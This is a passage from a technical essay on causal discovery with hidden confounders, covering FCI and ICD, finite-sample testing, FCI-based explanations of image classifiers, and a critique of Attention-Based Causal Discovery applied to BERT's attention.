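Each rule is sound, meaning that it never adds a mark on which members of the equivalence class disagree. Whether the rules find every shared mark remained an open question for years. Zhang notes that an earlier set of rules finds all the shared arrowheads and that his additions find all the shared tails. His *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery* (2008) shows that, with the extra rules, FCI discovers every aspect of the causal structure that dependence and independence determine, so its output is the maximally informative PAG.

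The theorem assumes that every test gives the right answer, and outside knowledge such as layer order can still resolve some circles.

### Testing with a finite sample

With real data, the sample correlation of A and D will not be exactly 0, and the algorithm has to decide whether it is close enough. For Gaussian variables the usual method is the Fisher z test. If r is the sample partial correlation of two variables given a set S, n is the number of observations and |S| is the number of variables in S, then

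z = √(n − |S| − 3) × ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

When the true partial correlation is zero, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. At a significance level of 0.05, the algorithm counts the pair as dependent if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and as independent otherwise.

The table gives the size of z for the running example when the sample correlations equal the true ones.

| Pair | True correlation | Size of z, n = 1,000 | Size of z, n = 20 |
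|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.58 | 20.8 | 2.7 |
| B and D | 0.33 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| B and D given A and C | 0.50 | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D given B | −0.25 | 8.1 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 observations, FCI recovers the correct PAG. With 20, the z of 1.4 for B and D is below the 1.96 threshold, so FCI deletes the edge between them. This leaves A o–o B and C o–o D, with no arrowheads and nothing to indicate L. Someone reading this graph as the last section described would wrongly conclude that no hidden variable acts directly on both B and D, when the sample was too small to show one.

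In the third row, controlling for A and C removes some of the unrelated variation in B and D, so their dependence would be detectable even with 20 observations. But FCI runs the unconditional test first and deletes an edge after a single finding of independence.

Actual samples vary around these values. With 20 observations, the correlation between B and D would be high enough to keep the edge in roughly three out of ten samples. The chance of keeping the edge reaches one half at about 35 observations.

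FCI treats a failure to detect dependence as independence, which statisticians normally warn against. A higher significance level keeps more edges, including false ones. Because the algorithm uses the same level for a large number of tests, the level isn't the error rate of the finished graph, and Colombo and colleagues treat it as a tuning parameter.

There is also no general rule for how large a sample is enough. Zhang (2008), in *Error probabilities for inference*, explains that under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone, these procedures are only pointwise consistent. For any particular causal structure, the probability of error approaches zero as the sample grows, but no finite sample size limits it for all structures at once, because dependences can be arbitrarily weak. He proves a similar result for the directions of edges even when the skeleton is already known. If L entered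 both equations of the running example with a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 1, the correlation of B and D would be 0.005, and the test would need about 155,000 observations to have an even chance of keeping the edge.

The formula for z also assumes that the variables are Gaussian and the observations are independent. Other kinds of data need other tests, such as a chi-square test for categorical variables. The attention studies apply the same general procedure to correlations computed from an attention matrix.

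### How one wrong answer spreads

Every step of FCI relies on earlier test results, so one mistake can cause others. Bazaluk and colleagues describe false findings of independence that lead to one wrong orientation after another. The example with E shows how this happens.

Suppose there are 100 observations, and that the sample correlations again equal the true ones. B and E are dependent, because L affects B directly and E through D, but their correlation is only 0.17. This gives a z of 1.7, so FCI deletes their edge with an empty separating set. Deleting the edge is correct, since B and E really are independent given D. The separating set is wrong, because it should contain D. When FCI reaches the triple B, D, E, it finds that D is not in the separating set and makes D a collider. The output is

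A o→ B ↔ D ←o C, with E o→ D.

This wrongly implies that D does not cause E. D and E have a correlation of 0.50, and the test for an edge between them gave a clear result, but a weak dependence between two other variables was enough to reverse the edge.

C and E are independent only given D, so D is not a collider between them, but plain FCI ignores this contradiction. Colombo and colleagues describe a conservative variant that checks all the separating sets it can find among the neighbours and orients a collider only if the middle variable is in none of them. For B and E, it would find both the empty set and {D}, mark the triple as ambiguous, and leave it unoriented. If the later rules also use only unambiguous triples, applying the non-collider rule to C, D and E then correctly gives D → E. Colombo and colleagues note that with finite samples, standard FCI tends to orient too many colliders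 and can produce long chains of bidirected edges, so some of the ↔ edges in a published PAG may come from test errors of this sort.

A false finding of dependence can also obscure a hidden cause. If chance correlation kept an edge between A and D, B would no longer be the middle of an open triple A, B, D, so the edge B ↔ D would lose its arrowhead at B and become B o→ D. The hidden cause L would then be possible rather than certain.

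### Iterative Causal Discovery

The attention studies use a later algorithm, Iterative Causal Discovery (ICD), which reorders the tests. *Iterative Causal Discovery in the Possible Presence of Latent Confounders* (Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues, 2021) is motivated by a weakness of FCI. FCI's first search may already use large conditioning sets, for which tests are least reliable, and its second search depends on the resulting graph. If FCI wrongly deletes an edge early, the deletion also removes a candidate from later conditioning sets, so FCI may then keep an edge it should have deleted.

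ICD has a single loop. In round r, for each remaining edge, it does the following:

1. It forms conditioning sets of exactly r variables. Each of these must be at most r steps from the same end of the edge, along a path of the kind that FCI's second search uses, and all the variables on that path must also be in the set.
2. It deletes the edge if any of these sets makes the pair independent.

At the end of each round, the algorithm orients the graph as far as the rules allow, and round r + 1 starts from the result. Round 0 tests without conditioning, round 1 conditions only on neighbours, and later rounds may also condition on variables further away. Optionally, the algorithm leaves out any variable that, given the edge marks so far, cannot be an ancestor of either end of the edge being tested.

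In the A–B–D–C example, ICD runs six tests in round 0, deletes three edges and orients the rest. This already gives the final PAG. In round 1, it tests whether B and D are independent given A, then given C. It doesn't test A and B given D, because the arrowheads show that D is an ancestor of neither. ICD stops after eight tests, whereas FCI runs fifteen distinct ones.

ICD orients the graph in every round, so a user can stop it after any round. If the tests so far were right, all the marks are correct, though the graph may have more edges and more circles than the final one. Rohekar and colleagues call this the anytime property. An earlier version of FCI that limits the size of the conditioning sets has it too.

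Rohekar and colleagues first compared the algorithms on 100 random graphs of 15 to 35 variables, using the true independences in place of statistical test results. ICD needed fewer tests than FCI on every graph. FCI took 1.3 times as long as ICD with 15 variables and 5.6 times as long with 35. They then generated linear Gaussian data from 100 graphs with 15 variables, in samples of 100 to 3,000 observations. ICD kept more false edges than FCI and RFCI but lost fewer true ones. It had the best overall score for the skeleton and the most accurate edge marks.

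For finding hidden causes, that is probably a good tradeoff, since losing an edge can remove the evidence of a confounder. But ICD can still miss a weak dependence at the start. With 20 observations, it would delete the edge between B and D in round 0, as FCI does. Its speed advantage also shrinks when nearly every pair of variables has an edge, because the two algorithms then consider similar conditioning sets.

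### Rerunning the algorithm on resampled data

FCI and ICD each return one graph with no indication of how close any decision was, so an edge with a z of 2.0 looks the same as one with a z of 20. Bootstrapping is a simple remedy. The analyst samples the original rows with replacement to make new datasets of the same size, learns a PAG from each, and counts how often each edge and mark appears. Sani and colleagues did this with 50 resampled datasets for their bird classifier and 100 for their pneumonia classifier, and used each edge's frequency as a rough measure of its stability. For the bird classifier, they also used conditioning sets of at most four variables, because tests with larger sets would have had little power.

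In the running example, resampling would expose both of the errors above. With 20 observations, the edge between B and D would appear in only some replicates. With 100 observations, the edge between D and E would change direction between replicates as the correlation of B and E crossed the threshold.

Resampling only measures sensitivity to the particular rows in the dataset, so an edge that appears in 95 per cent of replicates does not have a 95 per cent probability of being real. If the variables violate faithfulness, or the test assumes linear relations when the true ones are curved, every replicate has the same problem and the same wrong edge may appear each time.

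### Learners that avoid independence tests

Other methods fit a model of the whole system, so that no single test decides an edge. Differentiable methods do this by gradient descent. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2025) represents each variable as a flexible function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The noise terms of different variables can correlate, and a hidden common cause appears as a correlation between two of them. In the running example, B = A + (L + noise) and D = C + (L + noise), so the terms in brackets have a correlation of 0.5. The algorithm searches for the graph and the noise correlations that make the data most probable, with a penalty for each edge.

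This approach allows nonlinear relations and feedback loops, both of which the MAG framework leaves out or makes harder. Sethuraman and Fekri report better results than existing methods on simulated data and on gene perturbation experiments. But their method is designed for data from interventions. In their simulations, they recovered the graph perfectly from observational data combined with a separate intervention on every variable. Which interventions would be enough in general is still an open problem. The earlier differentiable methods they mention that allow hidden confounders are all limited to linear relations.

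Another approach is to train a network to do causal discovery. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a transformer with about 139 million parameters on simulated datasets with known causal graphs. Given a new dataset, it outputs two tables: the probability that each variable causes each of the others, and the probability that each pair shares a hidden common cause. A pair can score highly in both, whereas a MAG has to represent a confounded effect with a plain arrow. Blöbaum and colleagues believe their model is the first of its kind to output confounding separately. A similar model, CDFM, which appeared after their first draft, marks confounding with bidirected edges in a single table, where a direct effect takes priority.

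On 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets, FoundCause had the best average scores among 19 methods. Its structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges that differ from the true graph, was 0.875 per variable, compared with 0.956 for the runner-up. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges found, was 0.531 against 0.516. The F1 margin is small, and FoundCause still makes many errors.

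FoundCause's outputs also differ in meaning from the marks of a PAG. In the running example, FCI leaves a circle at A because the independences cannot determine the mark there, while FoundCause gives a probability. That probability has to come partly from patterns in the simulated training data, such as typical noise shapes and mechanisms. Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models face the same limits as other methods and that the training data act as a prior. This prior may suit economic or biological data better than activations, which few simulators were built to resemble.

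### Scoring the learners

Real datasets with known hidden causes are rare, so researchers mostly test these algorithms on simulations. They generate a random DAG, hide some of its variables, simulate data, and compare the learned graph with the correct one. Rohekar and colleagues, for example, hid half of the variables that had no causes and at least two effects.

*Addressing pitfalls in implicit unobserved confounding synthesis* (Sun, Markham and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with a common shortcut, in which researchers correlate the noise terms of some pairs of variables instead of simulating the hidden variables. To keep the noise covariances mathematically valid, they usually set the variance of each noise term to 1 plus the sum of the sizes of its covariances with the others. One problem is that this excludes many realistic cases. Suppose one hidden variable affects five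 recorded ones as strongly as L affects B and D. Every pair of noise terms should then have a correlation of 0.5, but the shortcut cannot produce this, because each term's variance would have to exceed the sum of its four covariances. One would expect hidden causes with many strong effects in a transformer, given its residual stream.

The other problem is that the shortcut adds confounding only to pairs in which neither variable causes the other. This omits confounded effects such as Y1 → Y2 in the modified medical experiment, so an algorithm could do well on such a benchmark without being tested on one.

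Sun and colleagues propose generating a full DAG, hiding variables anywhere in it, including ones with recorded causes, and then deriving the correct ancestral graph from the DAG. Pretrained models are also hard to evaluate when the simulators used for training overlap with those used for testing, because a model may score well by learning patterns specific to the simulator. Blöbaum and colleagues cite CausalArena, a comparison of classical and pretrained methods, which identified this overlap as a central problem.

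## Image classifiers explained through annotated features

In 2020, Sani and colleagues proposed using FCI to explain what an image classifier responds to. For a set of images, they recorded the classifier's predicted label Ŷ (the true label is Y) and features that people had annotated, such as a bird's wing shape or fluid around a lung. They then learned a PAG over the features and the prediction. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, not its weights or activations, so an outside auditor could apply it to a company's classifier. Sani and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and the simulation and some of the results changed between versions.

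### Why an incomplete feature list needs a PAG

Single pixels make poor explanations because changing one background pixel does nothing, while photographing the same subject against a different background may change the label. Named features are more useful, but they introduce confounding. The prediction is a function of the pixels, so an analyst who records every pixel has no hidden causes to worry about, but nobody can list every feature that matters. If a classifier responds to unrecorded lighting, and lighting varies with a recorded feature, that feature will correlate with the prediction even if it doesn't affect it.

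Sani and colleagues assume that the true label affects the features, and that the features may affect one another and together determine the pixels, apart from noise. They tell FCI only that the prediction Ŷ causes none of the features, since labelling an image doesn't change what was photographed. Every edge between a feature Z and the prediction therefore has an arrowhead at Ŷ. Z → Ŷ means that the feature causes the prediction, Z ↔ Ŷ means that they only share a hidden cause, and Z o→ Ŷ means that either or both may be true. Here, a feature causes the prediction if changing it in the scene, and letting the image change with it, would change the prediction.

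They use Shapley values to show what can go wrong without such a graph. A Shapley value gives each feature a share of a prediction by averaging how much the feature adds over every order in which the features could enter. In their example,

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂,

and the three features are correlated. Take an image on which Z₁ has its average value. A version of the method that adjusts for recorded confounders gives Z₁ a share of −½μ₀Cov(Z₁, Z₃) if the list is complete. If the analyst leaves out Z₃, the share is zero. With μ₀ = 1 and a covariance of 0.5, that is zero instead of −0.25. On images where Z₁ isn't average, the shortened list usually gives it a share other than zero, so the example shows that individual explanations can be wrong, not that the method would always miss Z₁.

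### The shapes simulation

An early version of the paper tests the idea on 5,000 artificial black-and-white images. Each may contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R). The bars tend not to appear together, because H has probability u and V has probability 1 − u, where u is a new random number for each image. Circles appear half the time, independently of the bars. Horizontal bars and circles both make rectangles more likely. The label depends only on vertical bars and circles:

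log-odds of Y = 1: −0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C.

Sani and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to predict Y from the pixels, and it classified 81 per cent of 2,000 test images correctly. The labels are partly random, so even a classifier that detected every shape perfectly would reach only 81.4 per cent, by predicting 1 whenever the image contains a vertical bar or a circle.

They then treated the circles as unannotated and ran FCI on H, V, R and Ŷ. The table gives the relevant dependences, calculated for the best possible classifier.

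| Pair | Before conditioning | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| V and R | R in 62% of images with V, 67% of those without | No difference, given H |
| H and Ŷ | Ŷ = 1 in 67% of images with H, 83% of those without | No difference, given V |
| R and Ŷ | R in 65% of images with Ŷ = 1, 62% of those with Ŷ = 0 | 73% and 62%, given V = 0 |

FCI deletes the edge between V and R, with separating set {H}, and the edge between H and Ŷ, with separating set {V}. Four edges remain, forming a ring: H–V, V–Ŷ, Ŷ–R and R–H. R lies between H and Ŷ but is not in their separating set, so it is a collider and both of its edges get an arrowhead at R. Ŷ lies between V and R but is not in their separating set, so it is a collider too. The edge between R and Ŷ now has an arrowhead at each end:

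H o→ R ↔ Ŷ ←o V, with H o–o V.

This is the running example from the last section, with the missing circle as L and an added edge between the two outer variables. The graph correctly implies that adding or removing a rectangle would not change the prediction, and that something outside the list affects both the rectangle's presence and the prediction.

The vertical bar, V, gets an o→ edge to Ŷ because nothing determines the mark at V. If another recorded variable affected V and was independent of H, V would be a collider between that variable and H, and FCI would draw V → Ŷ. Sani and colleagues point out that a somewhat different simulation could have produced this directed edge. The graph shows V only as a possible cause of Ŷ, although V is an actual cause.

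They also conclude that changing the horizontal bar would make no difference. That is true in the simulation, but it doesn't follow from this PAG, which has no edge between H and Ŷ but still allows the indirect path H → V → Ŷ. Their text describes H as independent of the response before conditioning, which would rule out such a path. But their equations link the two bars through u, which produces the 67 and 83 per cent in the table.

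FCI can also easily miss the bidirected edge. Before conditioning, the associations along two paths between R and Ŷ nearly cancel. Circles make both rectangles and Ŷ = 1 more likely. Vertical bars also make Ŷ = 1 more likely, but images with them tend to have fewer horizontal bars and therefore fewer rectangles. With the best possible classifier and 5,000 images, the z statistic for the association between R and Ŷ would be about 2.2. At a significance level of 0.05, FCI would delete the edge in roughly four samples out of ten, removing the evidence of the circle.

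In the early version, Sani and colleagues could only hope that the network had learned to rely on vertical bars and circles, so in the 2023 version they rebuilt the simulation to know what the classifier uses. One network now detects the shapes, and a logistic regression predicts the label from its detections. The regression was 77.89 per cent accurate, again close to the maximum, and its coefficients confirmed that the prediction depends only on the two bars. This time they left out the horizontal bar, which affects both the prediction and a triangle (T), and FCI returned T ↔ Ŷ and V o→ Ŷ.

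The arrowhead at T comes from the circle, which in this version makes triangles more likely but is independent of the vertical bar and the prediction. The arrowhead at Ŷ comes from the constraint that predictions cause no features. Without that constraint, the edge would be T ←o Ŷ. In both simulations, FCI can rule out a shape as a cause only because the list includes another shape that is connected to it and is independent of the prediction given some conditioning set. A real list of annotations may contain no such feature.

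### Birds

For a real classifier, Sani and colleagues used the Caltech-UCSD collection of 11,788 bird photographs, each labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They grouped species into nine categories, such as gulls and woodpeckers, and reduced the larger categories to roughly balance them, leaving 3,538 images. ResNet18 predicted the category correctly for 86.57 per cent of the test images. The researchers merged the attributes into 26 features with a few values each, because rare combinations of values would have weakened the statistical tests.

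Across the 50 bootstrap samples, size, eye colour and bill shape most often had a → or o→ edge to the prediction. The early version, which used 40 samples and counted only o→ edges, lists the exact frequencies:

| Feature | Share of samples with an o→ edge to Ŷ |
|---|---|
| Size | 82.5% |
| Bill length, bill shape | 62.5% each |
| Eye colour | 57.5% |
| Each of the other 22 features | 52.5% |

Sani and colleagues say that they have less confidence in the other features. But 22 features each had an edge to the prediction in exactly 21 of the 40 samples, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the edges had appeared independently. More probably, FCI joined all 26 features to the prediction in the same 21 samples, in which case 52.5 per cent would be a baseline and not evidence about any particular feature. Size, the only feature that stands out clearly, would then have had an edge in 12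 of the other 19 samples, bill length and bill shape in four each, and eye colour in two.

Under the assumed model, a run of FCI might join every pair of variables because nearly every feature of a bird depends on its category, which isn't in the graph. Suppose the classifier also uses something unannotated that differs between categories, such as water in the background of gull photographs. Category is then a hidden common cause of the features and the prediction, and no set of recorded features can separate any feature from the prediction. With every pair of variables joined, FCI has no colliders to orient. The correct PAG would have an o→ edge to the prediction from each of the 26 features, including any that the network ignores.

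In that case, a missing edge only means that a test failed to detect a dependence. Sani and colleagues set the significance level at 10⁻⁵, which would mean a threshold of about 4.4 for a z test, so FCI would miss many moderate dependences. The frequencies would then mostly measure how strongly each feature correlates with the prediction after conditioning on up to four others. The true category is known for every photograph, and adding it to the graph would remove one large confounder. However, tests that condition on it would be weak when the prediction nearly always agrees with it.

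### Chest X-rays

The other real classifier detects pneumonia. Sani and colleagues took 120 images that a radiologist had marked as pneumonia and 120 whose reports had "no findings" from the ChestX-ray8 collection, then dropped one image for missing information. The features are seven findings extracted from the radiologists' reports: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), fluid around the lung (effusion), infiltration, mass, nodule, and air around the lung (pneumothorax). They report 74.55 per cent accuracy for ResNet18 on 50 test images. That figure isn't possible with 50 images, though 41 correct out of 55 would give it.

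The edges from atelectasis, infiltration and effusion to the prediction were the most stable across the bootstrap samples, appearing sometimes as → and sometimes as o→. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

The choice of control images provides another explanation. None of the 119 controls had any findings, so all seven features are zero for them, and any image with a finding must be a pneumonia case. Suppose effusion appears in 36 of the 120 pneumonia images, and the classifier gets three quarters of each group right without responding to effusion. It would then predict pneumonia for 75 per cent of the images with effusion and about 46 per cent of the others. With 239 images, z would be about 3.2, well above the threshold for the 0.05 significance level used here. The stable features might simply be the most common findings among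 the pneumonia cases.

Directed edges don't resolve this. An image could become a control only if it had none of the findings, so each finding affected which images entered the sample. This is selection, as in the drug trial with dropouts, so a tail at effusion may mean only that effusion influenced selection. Sani and colleagues omit selection from their account of PAGs as irrelevant to their purposes, but it seems to matter a good deal in this dataset.

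### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

Sani and colleagues compared their graphs with two popular methods that explain one image at a time. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around an image and highlights the patches that count for or against the label. SHAP assigns approximate Shapley values to the pixels. With default settings, both highlighted much of the bird or large areas of lung. A user can't tell from a highlighted wing whether its shape, pattern or colour mattered, and neither method summarises the classifier's behaviour across images. Sani and colleagues conclude that both methods are "largely uninformative" for the study's goals but may be valuable elsewhere.

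The comparison mainly shows the value of annotations. FCI received 26 named features and LIME received pixels, so only FCI could answer in terms of wing shape. An ordinary regression of the prediction on the same features would also separate wing shape from wing colour. Sani and colleagues say the annotations make it possible to separate overlapping features. To show what the causal analysis adds, they would need to give the competing methods the same features, as they did on paper in the Shapley example.

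Their main example is also uncertain. In this comparison, the 2023 version says that wing shape and wing pattern matter to the classifier and wing colour does not, and a figure caption calls the first two the most stable causes. The results section of the same version instead names size, eye colour and bill shape.

### Annotations are not activations

None of the variables in these graphs is an activation. An edge from wing pattern to the prediction would mean that a bird's wing pattern affects the prediction it gets. It wouldn't locate wing pattern in any layer, or show that the network represents it as a separate quantity. Sani and colleagues still consider the graph useful if it captures some of the classifier's inner workings. If the network's internal representation has nothing to do with the annotated features, they expect those features not to appear as causes. But such features may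 still get o→ edges because of confounding, as in the bird example.

Annotations are also imperfect records of what is in the image. Suppose a network responds only to wing pattern, which takes two values. Annotators record it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and wing colour matches the true pattern 80 per cent of the time. Among birds recorded as having pattern 1, the network predicts 1 for 94 per cent of those with the matching colour and 50 per cent of the rest. FCI would keep an edge between colour and prediction, although colour has no effect, because conditioning on the recorded pattern doesn't fully control for the true pattern. Merging values has a similar effect. The bird study puts blue, yellow and red in a single colour category, so a network that distinguishes blue birds from yellow ones uses information missing from the recorded colour.

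### Checking the graph by intervention

Sani and colleagues judged both graphs learned from real data by whether the causes looked sensible. This is weak evidence for an auditing tool, since auditors look for causes that are not sensible. They give two cases where people found such a cause. In a study of skin-cancer detection, violet marks on the images strongly affected whether a commercial classifier called a lesion cancerous. Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", but "monocular" once someone had crudely lightened the skin in the picture. In both cases the evidence came from comparing versions of an image with and without the suspected cause, which is an intervention. Anyone who can submit images to a classifier can do this without FCI. The observational method would mainly help when nobody can edit the feature convincingly, or when someone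 needs to choose which features to edit.

A later version of the paper names validation as a limitation. Nobody knows the true causal graph of a real classifier, so the inferred graph can't be compared with it. Sani and colleagues suggest generating realistic altered X-rays, for example by adding effusion and only the changes it would cause, then checking whether the classifier's predictions change as the graph implies. They expected progress in generative models to make this feasible soon. They also propose asking users and doctors whether the explanations help them.

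They reply to the objection that a PAG may contain little but circles by arguing that the analysis hasn't failed. Such a result supports only the negative conclusion that the features and background assumptions are not enough to identify the causes. Stronger assumptions, such as that certain features cannot cause one another, can help where experts can defend them.

The need for annotations is harder to avoid. Sani and colleagues tried several methods for extracting features automatically and found none suitable. One learns the smallest edit to an image that changes its causal effect on an outcome. Applied to a classifier, it would find only the smallest set of pixel edits that changes the prediction, and those edits may not correspond to features a person could name. Another relies on an object detector that itself needs labelled training data. Autoencoders, networks that learn a compressed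 version of their input, produce features without labels, but a person may not be able to interpret or change them. Some candidate features may also be exact functions of others, which most causal discovery algorithms cannot handle, so a person would still have to choose which to keep.

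## Reading a causal graph from BERT's attention

Attention-Based Causal Discovery (ABCD) doesn't need annotations because its variables are the tokens of a text. It doesn't need a dataset either, because it works from a single input. Rohekar and colleagues run BERT once on that input, take the attention matrix from the last layer, and convert it into a table of correlations between tokens. FCI or ICD can then learn a PAG from the table, because the partial correlations they test can all be computed from the pairwise ones.

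Other researchers had already used attention for causal discovery by training a new attention-based network on a dataset and treating high attention weights as possible causal relations. This gives one graph for the whole dataset. Rohekar and colleagues wanted a separate graph for each input, because people can make similar choices for different reasons, and they wanted to use pretrained networks.

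They also consider raw attention weights an unreliable guide to what influences a prediction. A high weight indicates only a pairwise association, which may run through a third token or come from a hidden common cause. Researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights explain a network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that they don't, while Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found that it depends on the task.

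### The derivation

The argument compares a linear SCM with an attention head and finds that their covariances have the same form. The SCM has one variable for each token:

X = GX + ΛU.

Here G(i, j) is the strength of the arrow from X_j to X_i, or zero if there is no arrow. U is a list of independent Gaussian noise terms, one per variable, and the diagonal matrix Λ sets how strongly each noise term affects its variable. If the graph has no cycles and the list puts causes before effects, G has nonzero entries only below the diagonal. Solving for X gives

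X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ sums the effects of one variable on another along every route between them, because it equals I + G + G² + … + Gⁿ⁻¹. G contains the effects along single arrows, G² contains those along routes of two arrows, and so on. Suppose X₁ affects X₂ with strength 0.5, X₂ affects X₃ with strength 0.4, and X₁ also affects X₃ directly with strength 0.2. The indirect route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the entry for the total effect of X₁ on X₃ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

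If C_U is the covariance matrix of the noise terms, the covariance matrix of X is

C_X = ((I − G)⁻¹Λ) C_U ((I − G)⁻¹Λ)ᵀ,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

On the attention side, write the tokens' value vectors as the rows of a matrix V and the head's results as the rows of Z. The weighted sum from the opening section then becomes

Z = AV.

Each column of V contains one number per token. Rohekar and colleagues treat a column of V as one draw of the noise terms, and the same column of Z as the resulting values of the variables. The attention matrix A is the same for every column, just as (I − G)⁻¹Λ is the same for every draw. If C_V is the covariance matrix of the values, then

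C_Z = A C_V Aᵀ.

They next argue from the central limit theorem that C_V approaches the identity matrix, which would mean that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and equally variable. This leaves

C_Z = AAᵀ.

Finally, they set C_X equal to C_Z, which makes A the counterpart of (I − G)⁻¹Λ. On this interpretation, the attention weight A(i, j) measures the total effect of token j on token i.

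The correlation of two tokens is ρ(i, j) = C(i, j) / √(C(i, i) C(j, j)), where C = AAᵀ. This is the cosine similarity of their rows of attention weights, so tokens correlate strongly when they distribute their attention similarly. ICD learns the PAG from these correlations and the partial correlations derived from them. Rohekar and colleagues point out that a single forward pass provides all the numbers needed for this, and that the resulting independence test is specific to the context of that sequence.

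### Three tokens

Suppose the attention matrix A for a three-token input has the rows (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The diagonal entries of AAᵀ are 0.66, 0.46 and 0.46. For tokens 1 and 2, the off-diagonal entry is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.31, so their correlation is 0.31 / √(0.66 × 0.46) ≈ 0.56.

| Tokens | Entry of AAᵀ | Correlation | Partial correlation given the remaining token |
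|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Tokens 1 and 3 are correlated, but almost all of the correlation disappears given token 2. If the test counts 0.31 as dependence and −0.03 as independence, the algorithm deletes the edge between tokens 1 and 3 and records {2} as their separating set. Token 2 is then not a collider, and no rule settles any of the marks:

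1 o–o 2 o–o 3.

This is the PAG with five explanations from the section on edge marks. If the input were "the film dragged", one explanation would be that the writer's choice of "film" led to the other two words. Another would be that "film" led to "dragged", while something unrecorded led to "the" and "film".

### Theorem 1

In their main theorem, Rohekar and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the true graph of the SCM that generated a sequence belongs to the equivalence class that a sound algorithm learns from AAᵀ. They assume that every training sequence came from an SCM, though each sequence may have its own SCM with its own graph. They also assume that each token has a unique output embedding in the deepest attention layer, so that the embedding identifies the token, and that the causal Markov condition and faithfulness hold.

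BERT is trained to predict hidden tokens from the embeddings at their positions. Rohekar and colleagues take this kind of training to satisfy the requirement of unique embeddings. In their proof, they then argue that because each embedding stands for exactly one token, the causal relations among the tokens carry over to the embeddings. The algorithm infers the causal graph from the embeddings' covariance, which the derivation above gives.

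The weak step is the claim that the causal relations carry over. An embedding can identify its token without having the right correlations with other embeddings. For instance, a network could gather all its context in the earlier layers and then have each token attend almost entirely to itself in the last layer. Its embeddings might still identify the tokens, and its predictions might be just as good. But AAᵀ would be close to the identity matrix, so ABCD would return a graph with no edges, whatever process had produced the text.

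The assumption about the source is also too weak to determine a graph. Since each sequence may have its own SCM, any collection of sequences could come from SCMs with no arrows, each with noise that produces its sequence. The same sequences, with the same frequencies, could also come from SCMs with many arrows. The training data from both sources would be identical, so ABCD would return the same graph for both, although the true graphs differ. To rule this out, the theorem would need another assumption about how the graphs of different sequences are related.

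Even a sensible prediction strategy can produce the wrong correlations. Suppose three tokens come from a chain, 1 → 2 → 3. The best predictors of a masked token are its neighbours in the chain, whether causes or effects. A network might therefore learn the attention rows (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), with very small weights in place of the zeros. Tokens 1 and 3 are independent given token 2 in the source, but their partial correlation given token 2 in AAᵀ is −0.60. A test with any reasonable power would keep an edge between them, so the learned class would not contain the true chain.

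This is only a toy calculation, and a trained network may learn other weights. But work on next-token prediction also suggests that a model can predict accurately without relying on causes. *CausalNTP* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the order of tokens in training is not enough by itself to make ordinary next-token prediction learn causal predictors. It proposes a different training objective, which pushes the model to use only direct causes and ignore other ancestors, descendants and unrelated variables. BERT's training has no such objective.

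### Why only the last layer

Rohekar and colleagues give two reasons for using the deepest attention layer. First, training ties that layer's embeddings to the tokens, as Theorem 1 requires. Second, tokens influence one another only through attention, so no step after this layer can change the relations between them. On their account, the earlier layers estimate the context, and the last layer's value vectors carry that context as the noise terms of the SCM.

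The values seem unlikely to be independent noise. By the last layer, each token's residual stream contains information that earlier attention blocks moved there from other tokens. Two tokens that received the same information will tend to have similar value vectors.

The derivation also leaves out part of the network. BERT predicts a token from the residual stream after the last layer, which includes everything the earlier layers added at that position, and Z = AV is only one head's contribution to it. The final embedding may identify a token even if Z does not, and its correlations with other embeddings may not match Z's.

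The last layer also has several heads, each with its own attention matrix. Rohekar and colleagues write that different heads learn different graphs for the same input, and they compare the combined result to a mixture model. But Theorem 1 refers to a single attention matrix and a single true graph, and their published algorithm takes "the attention matrix in the last layer" without explaining how to choose or combine heads. If two heads give incompatible PAGs, the theorem cannot be used to decide between them.

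### Are the values uncorrelated?

Replacing A C_V Aᵀ with AAᵀ requires the values of different tokens to be uncorrelated. The central limit theorem doesn't establish this, because it implies only that a sum of many independent contributions is approximately Gaussian, and two such sums can be strongly correlated.

Each column of V is the product of a matrix Y, whose rows are the token embeddings, and one column of a weight matrix. If the weight columns are independent and random, with entries that have mean zero and equal variance, as the argument seems to require, then the covariance of the values, C_V, is proportional to YYᵀ. Each entry of YYᵀ is the inner product of two tokens' embeddings, which is large when the embeddings are similar. C_V is therefore proportional to the identity matrix only if all the embeddings have the same length and are at right angles to one another. This is probably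 not true of a review that contains both "film" and "movie", because their embeddings are likely to be similar.

This can change the graph. In the three-token example, suppose the values of tokens 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5 and the other pairs are uncorrelated. The attention matrix A is unchanged, but the correct covariance is now A C_V Aᵀ.

| Quantity | With uncorrelated values | With a correlation of 0.5 between values 1 and 3 |
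|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of 2 and 3 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
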